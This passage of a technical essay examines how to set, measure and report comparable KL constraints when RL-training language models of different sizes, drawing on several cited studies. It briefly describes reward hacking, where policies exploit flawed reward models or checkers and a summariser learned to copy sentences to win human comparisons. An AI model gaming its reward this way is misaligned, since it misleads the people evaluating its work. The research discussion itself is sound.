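When a small model ends training with a higher KL than a large one, its lower starting skill may be the cause. A lab could test this by training both models on problems they solve equally often beforehand. If the small model still ends with a higher KL at the same coefficient, skill on those problems can't be the whole explanation.

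The experiment measures each version's KL from its own starting point, but the stronger version had already moved away from the weaker one during DPO. Its total change from the supervised model might have been just as large as the weaker version's. The same problem arises whenever a lab gives its large model more preference training than its small one and then measures each model's KL from the end of that training. The two versions also weren't equivalent at the end of the experiment, since the stronger start usually led to better results on test problems.

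### Three Pythia models at one coefficient

Çağatan and Akgün come closer to a direct test of size. Besides the runs with an entropy bonus, they trained their three Pythia models with an ordinary KL penalty, using the same coefficient (0.05) and learning rate for each. The 6.9B model trained stably and its KL stayed small.

The training setup divided rewards by a running standard deviation, so a simple difference in reward scale shouldn't explain the 6.9B model's small KL, though a difference in how much rewards vary within each prompt still could. The model may also have changed more slowly at the shared learning rate, or the result may be due to chance, since there was only one run per setting.

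The 2.8B model trained well with the KL penalty at a learning rate of 0.000001. With an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for writing responses it considers unlikely, the model failed even at a twentieth of that rate, and the KL between successive versions of the policy kept growing. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as a policy drifts from its base and so pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus has no such effect.

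They then reversed the sign of the bonus so that it rewarded confident responses. A coefficient of 0.05 kept the 1B model stable at the higher learning rate, with results close to those of the KL penalty. For the 2.8B model, they tried six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, and none gave a stable improvement. So a coefficient tuned on a small model can fail on a larger one, at least when the term it multiplies isn't KL.

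### Reward models that change with the policy

Labs often enlarge the reward model along with the policy, and a larger reward model can by itself change the right coefficient. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the reward model can matter by keeping the policy at 13B and using reward models of 13B and 70B, both trained on the same comparisons.

Using the 13B reward model to pick the best of several responses improved average test scores by 5.8 points, while using the 70B reward model improved them by 10.3. After PPO, the difference almost disappeared, with average scores of 62.2 and 62.8, although accuracy on school mathematics problems was 53% with the smaller reward model and 58% with the larger.

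Ivison and colleagues also found that tuning β was important for performance. A more accurate reward model might justify a lower β, since true quality then peaks at a higher KL. If a lab tunes β separately for a 13B policy with a 13B reward model and for a 70B policy with a 70B reward model, the best values may differ only because of the reward models.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a coefficient of 0.05 for its 1B and 2.8B Pythia policies and 0.1 for its 6.9B policy, but other settings changed too. The two smaller policies used PPO and reward models of their own size, while the 6.9B policy used GRPO and a 1B reward model, which saved memory. We therefore can't tell from these settings whether the higher coefficient constrained the largest model more tightly.

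The choice of 0.05 wasn't carefully optimised either. In a later test, 0.03 gave a higher gold reward, but the researchers had already finished their main experiments and kept 0.05. Published coefficients often result from practical decisions like this, which is another reason not to infer a scaling law from them.

### Reasoning training with little or no penalty

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses a tiny penalty coefficient or none. The reward usually comes from checking an answer, so the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, although it can still exploit a flawed checker.

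In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, on mathematics problems, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 at every size. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the penalty for a total KL of 100 nats would equal only about a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. Sharing the coefficient kept the recipe constant, but a penalty this weak can hardly have held the models at similar distances from their base models.

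The larger models learned more from the same number of problems, though the advantage levelled off above 32B. Mathematics training also made the larger models worse at a set of logic puzzles. This doesn't show that larger models forget more under the same constraint, because Tan and colleagues didn't match the models on KL. The larger models may have lost more because they had changed more.

When the penalty coefficient is zero, the objective no longer depends on the base policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves the model vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting. Something else, such as the learning rate or the number of steps, then has to limit how far the model moves from the base policy.

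The number of steps mattered a lot in the overtraining study by Chen and colleagues, which used no KL penalty. Over 20 passes, the share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so training increasingly went into problems it could already solve.

One experiment used a variant that gave less weight to correct answers and compared stopping after 5 passes with continuing to 20. The table shows success rates on one of the harder tests.

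| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| After 5 passes | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| After 20 passes | 38.9% | 77.9% |

Stopping early kept most of the improvement in single attempts and halved the loss over 256 attempts. In a run like this, the choice of when to stop partly replaces a KL penalty. Training S and L without a penalty for the same number of passes would not guarantee that they change equally, just as using the same β would not.

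KL is still worth measuring in runs without a KL penalty. It no longer limits training, but it shows how far each policy moved from the base policy under a particular recipe. These runs don't need the base policy's probabilities during training, so a lab may have to compute the KL afterwards from saved checkpoints.

Interpreting the figure also requires knowing the model's starting skill. If S and L both learned to solve the hard problem every time, S's higher KL would not mean that training had constrained it less, because S solved the problem less often to begin with.

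## Setting and reporting a comparable constraint across sizes

A shared coefficient or stopping point can leave S and L at very different KLs. A lab that wants to compare them has to choose a KL for each model and train to it, in roughly this order:

1. Decide what the two models should have in common.
2. Measure both base policies on the same prompts.
3. Turn the measurements into a KL target for each size.
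4. Train each model to its target.
5. Compare the models' behaviour at the matched point.
6. Report the targets, the measurements and the settings.

The lab should settle the first step before it sees any results, or it can pick whichever measure supports the conclusion it hoped for.

For the second step, the lab samples several responses to each prompt from both base policies, using the prompts, chat format and temperature planned for training. It uses the same samples to estimate the reward spread within each prompt, the base entropy, the response length in tokens and characters, and the starting rate of any behaviour it cares about, unless that behaviour is very rare. If a behaviour appears in none of 3,000 responses, the lab can be about 95% confident that its rate is below one in 1,000, but can't tell whether it is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

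### The yardstick sets the budget

Suppose the lab gives S a budget of 8 nats. L's budget depends on what the lab wants to match. The coefficients and gains below assume Gaussian rewards and ideal training. Under these assumptions, S has a coefficient of 0.25 and a gain of 4.0.

| What L should share with S | L's KL budget (nats) | L's coefficient, β | L's gain in reward | Highest possible rate of a behaviour that started at one in a million |
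|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible success rate on the hard problem | 2.2 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 20% |
| KL as a share of base entropy | 6.7 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 53% |
| Total KL | 8 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 63% |
| KL per character | 12 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 89% |
| Gain in reward | 22 | 0.09 | 4.0 | 100% |

The largest budget is ten times the smallest. A lab that can't choose one row can train L at several of these budgets. If L develops an unwanted behaviour at 2.2 nats and S doesn't at 8, a looser constraint can't be the reason, because no budget in the table is tighter than 2.2 nats. If the behaviour appears only at 22 nats, the claim that size caused it depends on having chosen equal reward as the basis for comparing constraints.

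### Reaching the target with a fixed coefficient

The simplest way to reach a target is to give each size its own coefficient, equal to σ divided by √(2 × target). For a target of 8 nats, the coefficient is 1.0/4 = 0.25 for S and 0.6/4 = 0.15 for L.

Real runs will usually miss the target KL, so these values are first guesses. In the ideal case, KL is proportional to 1/β², so multiplying β by √(measured KL/target KL) gives a better guess. If the target is 8 nats and L finishes a trial run at 5 nats with β at 0.15, the next value to try is 0.15 × √(5/8), or about 0.12.

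The formula also assumes that the software applies the intended penalty, which it often doesn't. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates of KL. One is the plain log ratio. The other adds a correction that makes every sampled value non-negative:

ln( policy(y) / base(y) ) + base(y) / policy(y) − 1

Code can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which training directly minimises. The researchers trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model and an 8B Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems with each combination of estimate and placement, at coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

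| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Pushes KL in the right direction on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Plain log ratio | Loss | No, it has no average effect | Often unstable |
| Non-negative | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| Non-negative | Loss | No | Stable |

GRPO made the last combination popular. At a coefficient of 0.05, using the first combination instead raised accuracy on mathematics tests by an average of 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. The choice of combination therefore affects some models more than others, and a reported coefficient means little unless the combination is reported too.

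The last combination is the one that penalises the KL with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos show that the ideal policy then becomes

policy(y) = β × base(y) / (λ − reward(y))

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The difference can be enormous for rare successes. If solving the hard problem earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.2, the ideal policies are:

| Penalty | S: success rate | S: KL (nats) | L: success rate | L: KL (nats) |
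|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended KL | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 60% | 2.1 |
| Swapped KL | 80% | 10.6 | 80% | 3.2 |

The swapped KL averages over the base policy's responses, so a response that the base policy almost never writes has little effect on it, even if training makes that response likely. L moves further under the intended penalty, but S moves further under the swapped one. These figures treat the whole response as one choice, whereas real code applies the penalty token by token. In practice, S might also never find a correct answer to learn from. Two labs using the same β could still disagree in good faith about which size moved further.

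### Adjusting the coefficient during training

The alternative is to fix the target and use a controller like the one from Ziegler and colleagues, which computes after each batch

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose L has a target of 8 nats, a β of 0.150 and a measured KL of 10.4 nats. The error is 0.3, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the KL on the next batch is 9.2 nats, the error is 0.15 and β rises by 1.5%, to about 0.155.

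The controller finds the right coefficient by trial and error, so it can be used without knowing the reward spread. But it adjusts slowly, and if L started with S's coefficient of 0.25, it would take at least 26 batches to reach 0.15. Every run also starts with a KL of zero, so β falls at first whether or not it was too high. If KL stayed far below the target for 50 batches, β would fall to 36% of its starting value, and the policy could easily overshoot the target before β recovered.

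*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a failure that may have begun this way. In a PPO run with an adaptive controller and an initial coefficient of 0.05, reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far from the base model that the penalty dominated the reward.

Some controllers keep β within bounds. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) used one such controller to train 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*. It multiplies β by 1.5 when KL is more than 20% above the target, divides it by 1.5 when KL is more than 20% below, and keeps it between 0.02 and 0.15. Bounds can prevent extreme swings, but they can also keep a model from meeting its KL target. S needs a β of 0.25 to stay at 8 nats, so with an upper limit of 0.15 its KL would rise to 22 nats, while L would stay on target. A lab that uses a controller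 should therefore report the KL each model actually reached.

"Adaptive KL control" doesn't always aim for a particular KL, either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on a signal from another model, and argues that no single coefficient chosen in advance can suit every pair of models. Its controller adjusts the coefficient in response to the training signal instead of steering towards a target KL. That may balance the objective well, but it gives no reason to expect two students to finish at the same KL.

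Controllers have become less common. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the current norm is a small fixed coefficient or, for many reasoning models, no KL term. The open-source library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, so a lab may need to write its own.

### LoGRA's budget for each update

Some recent methods limit how far the policy moves in a single update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, describe one that NVIDIA researchers developed mainly to save memory. It stores a compressed version of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights. Before each update, it predicts the average KL per token between the current policy and the updated one, then multiplies the update by

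√(budget / predicted KL)

up to a set maximum. KL grows with the square of a small change, so a prediction of four times the budget halves the update.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the same budget schedule for Qwen models with 1.5B, 7B and 27B parameters. The budget fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token over 300 updates, though the 27B runs stopped after 200. The effective budgets may still have differed, because the software reduced each budget by up to half to allow for small discrepancies between the program that generates responses and the program that trains the model.

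The models learned successfully at all three sizes, so the same schedule can work across a wide range, but this doesn't show that it constrained them equally. Only the 1.5B experiments compared different budgets. There, a constant budget of 0.00015 gave 71.0% accuracy on a mathematics test, and one ten times larger gave 63.4%. A 27B model might tolerate a larger or smaller budget.

Limiting the KL of each update doesn't fix the KL from the base policy, which also depends on how the updates' directions combine. Suppose S makes ten updates of 0.0002 nats per token, or 0.04 nats per response. If all ten push the same way, the total change in log-probability is ten times that of one update. KL grows roughly with the square of that change, so the KL from the base is about 100 × 0.04 = 4 nats. If the directions are unrelated, it is about 0.4 nats, and if the last five updates undo the first five,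 it is zero. A model whose updates point more consistently in one direction will end further from its base under the same per-update limit.

Lambert describes a similar shift in training for models that use tools over many turns. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent open models, dropped the penalty for moving away from the base policy. It instead limits the gap between the policy in training and the version that generated the responses. This gap can stay small throughout a run even if the model ends up far from where it started.

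### Errors in the measured KL

The easiest way to check a KL measurement is to run it before training starts, when the policy and its base are identical and the KL should be zero.

This check catches mismatched temperatures. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the lab samples at a temperature of 0.7 but scores the base policy at 1. The sampled probabilities become 77% and 23%, which adds 0.012 nats to the measured KL. Over 200 such choices, an untrained model would appear to have a KL of 2.5 nats. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mismatch by building the lower temperature into the base policy itself. Zhang and colleagues likewise use the same temperature for both policies when they predict the KL of an update.

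Sampling noise becomes a problem once the KL is above zero. With Gaussian rewards and ideal training, the log ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of √(2 × KL), or 4 nats at a KL of 8. The standard error of the measured KL is therefore about 0.4 nats with 100 responses and about 0.1 with 1,600. The lab can see this noise by repeating the measurement with fresh samples.

A poor estimator can make it much worse. Amini and colleagues measured the KL of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, repeated measurements gave:

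| Estimator | Average (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Non-negative estimate | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 | 0.11 |

In theory the non-negative estimate is correct on average, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low reading to numerical instability. Its large spread comes from responses that training has made rare. Suppose the base policy gave a certain refusal 10% of the time and the trained policy gives it once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 1,000 responses usually won't include it, which makes the estimate 0.1 nats too low. About one sample in 100 will include it, and the estimate will then be about 10 nats too high. If the plain and non-negative estimates disagree by more than their noise, the lab should find out why before trusting either.

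Truncation, in contrast, makes the KL look smaller than it is. Every token adds a KL of zero or more on average, so cutting a response short can only lower the total. If L's 8 nats were spread evenly over 300 tokens and the lab stopped every response at 200, it would measure 5.3 nats for L and still 8 for S. In a long run with a 27B model, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of test responses cut off by the length limit fell from 35% to 13%. Such a change could make measured KL rise even if the policy stayed the same distance from its base. Discarding the unfinished responses doesn't solve the problem, because it biases the sample toward short ones. The lab should raise the limit until truncation is rare in both models, and report how often it still happens.

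### Comparing the models at the matched point

Final checkpoints are a poor basis for comparison even when the KLs are accurate. If S ends at 12 nats and L at 8, the lab can't tell whether S behaves differently because of its size or its extra 4 nats. It is better to save checkpoints throughout both runs, plot reward and behaviour against KL, and compare the models at the same KL or at each model's own target.

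Two checkpoints at the same KL can still be at different stages of learning. For one task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL. Policies trained on 2 million samples fell well short of that estimate, and further training largely closed the gap. If L learns faster than S, it may be much closer to the highest reward it can reach at 8 nats. The lab can check by training both longer at the same KL target and seeing whether the reward keeps rising.

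Labs also need several runs at each size, because with only one they can't separate an effect of size from variation between runs. Amini and colleagues trained the same model five times with the plain KL estimate in the training loop, and both KL and reward varied widely. Using the exact KL at each token made both more consistent across runs.

The reward model may also suit one model size better than another, since it can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models against four public reward models, the best reward model depended on which model was being trained. In other experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL.

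If the reward model is more accurate on L's responses than on S's, L will look better at 8 nats because of the reward model, and that advantage might disappear with a different one. To test for this, the lab can have a more trusted judge compare pairs of responses from each base policy, then check how often the reward model agrees with the judge on S's pairs and on L's.

### Other measures of change

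A different measure might need less correction than KL. Chi-squared divergence, the trained policy's average of policy(y)/base(y) − 1, has the best theoretical case as a restraint. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward that depends on this divergence and on r, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's responses. Their result suggests penalising the square root of the divergence with a coefficient of

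σ × √(1 − r²)

In the RLHF test, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. Training with the best KL penalty gave a true reward of 16.81, while the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 with less variation between runs.

This doesn't make chi-squared better for comparing sizes. The recommended coefficient still depends on the reward spread, so with r at 0.8 it would be 0.6 for S and 0.36 for L, the same ratio as for KL. Chi-squared is also more sensitive to starting probabilities, which is a drawback here. Making the hard problem's solution certain takes about 10,000 times as much chi-squared divergence for S as for L, but three times as much KL.

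Win rate against the base policy is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response. It avoids the problems of length, tokenization and reward scale, but it measures improvement, and a model can change a great deal without improving. If training replaced every response with an equally good one in another style, the win rate would be 50%. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the trained model 88% of the time for cheerful text, with a KL target of 10 nats, and 86% of the time for vivid description, with a target of 6 nats. The win rates are nearly equal, although one model had a much larger KL budget.

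A model can also win human comparisons by changing in the wrong way. When the same researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, people preferred its summaries to the base policy's 96% of the time. The model had learned to copy, and 71% of its sentences came straight from the post. The researchers suspect that some judges looked mainly for copying because it was quick to check.

Counting copied sentences is a direct test of copying and works better for that purpose than any general measure of distance. The test also needs each model's starting rate, because the same reinforcement learning produced only 6% copied sentences in a model first trained on human-written summaries. But a behavioural test detects only what the lab thought to look for. KL limits every behaviour at once, including those nobody tested, so it is worth keeping KL and adding behavioural tests at the matched point.

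### What to report

A useful report for L could be a few lines long: "8.0 ± 0.1 nats per response from the supervised fine-tuned model, or 0.0053 nats per character; 1,600 responses at temperature 1, averaging 300 tokens, 1% truncated; plain log-ratio estimate; three runs." Readers could recalculate the comparison with another measure of constraint if they also had the same lines for S, the measurements of both base policies and the curves against KL.

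Many published comparisons leave out most of this. These questions help in judging a claim that models of different sizes were equally constrained:

- What were the models supposed to have in common, and did the lab decide that before seeing the results?
- Did the lab fix the coefficient or the KL, and what KL did each model actually reach?
- Is the KL per response, per token or per update, and which starting model does it refer to?
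- How likely was the behaviour in each base policy before training?
- Did the lab use the same estimator, temperature and length limit at every size, and did it measure a KL of zero before training?
- Was the reward model equally accurate on each model's responses?
- Does the difference between sizes appear along the whole curve and in repeated runs, or only at one pair of final checkpoints?
- Would the conclusion survive if the larger model had a budget two or three times smaller or larger?
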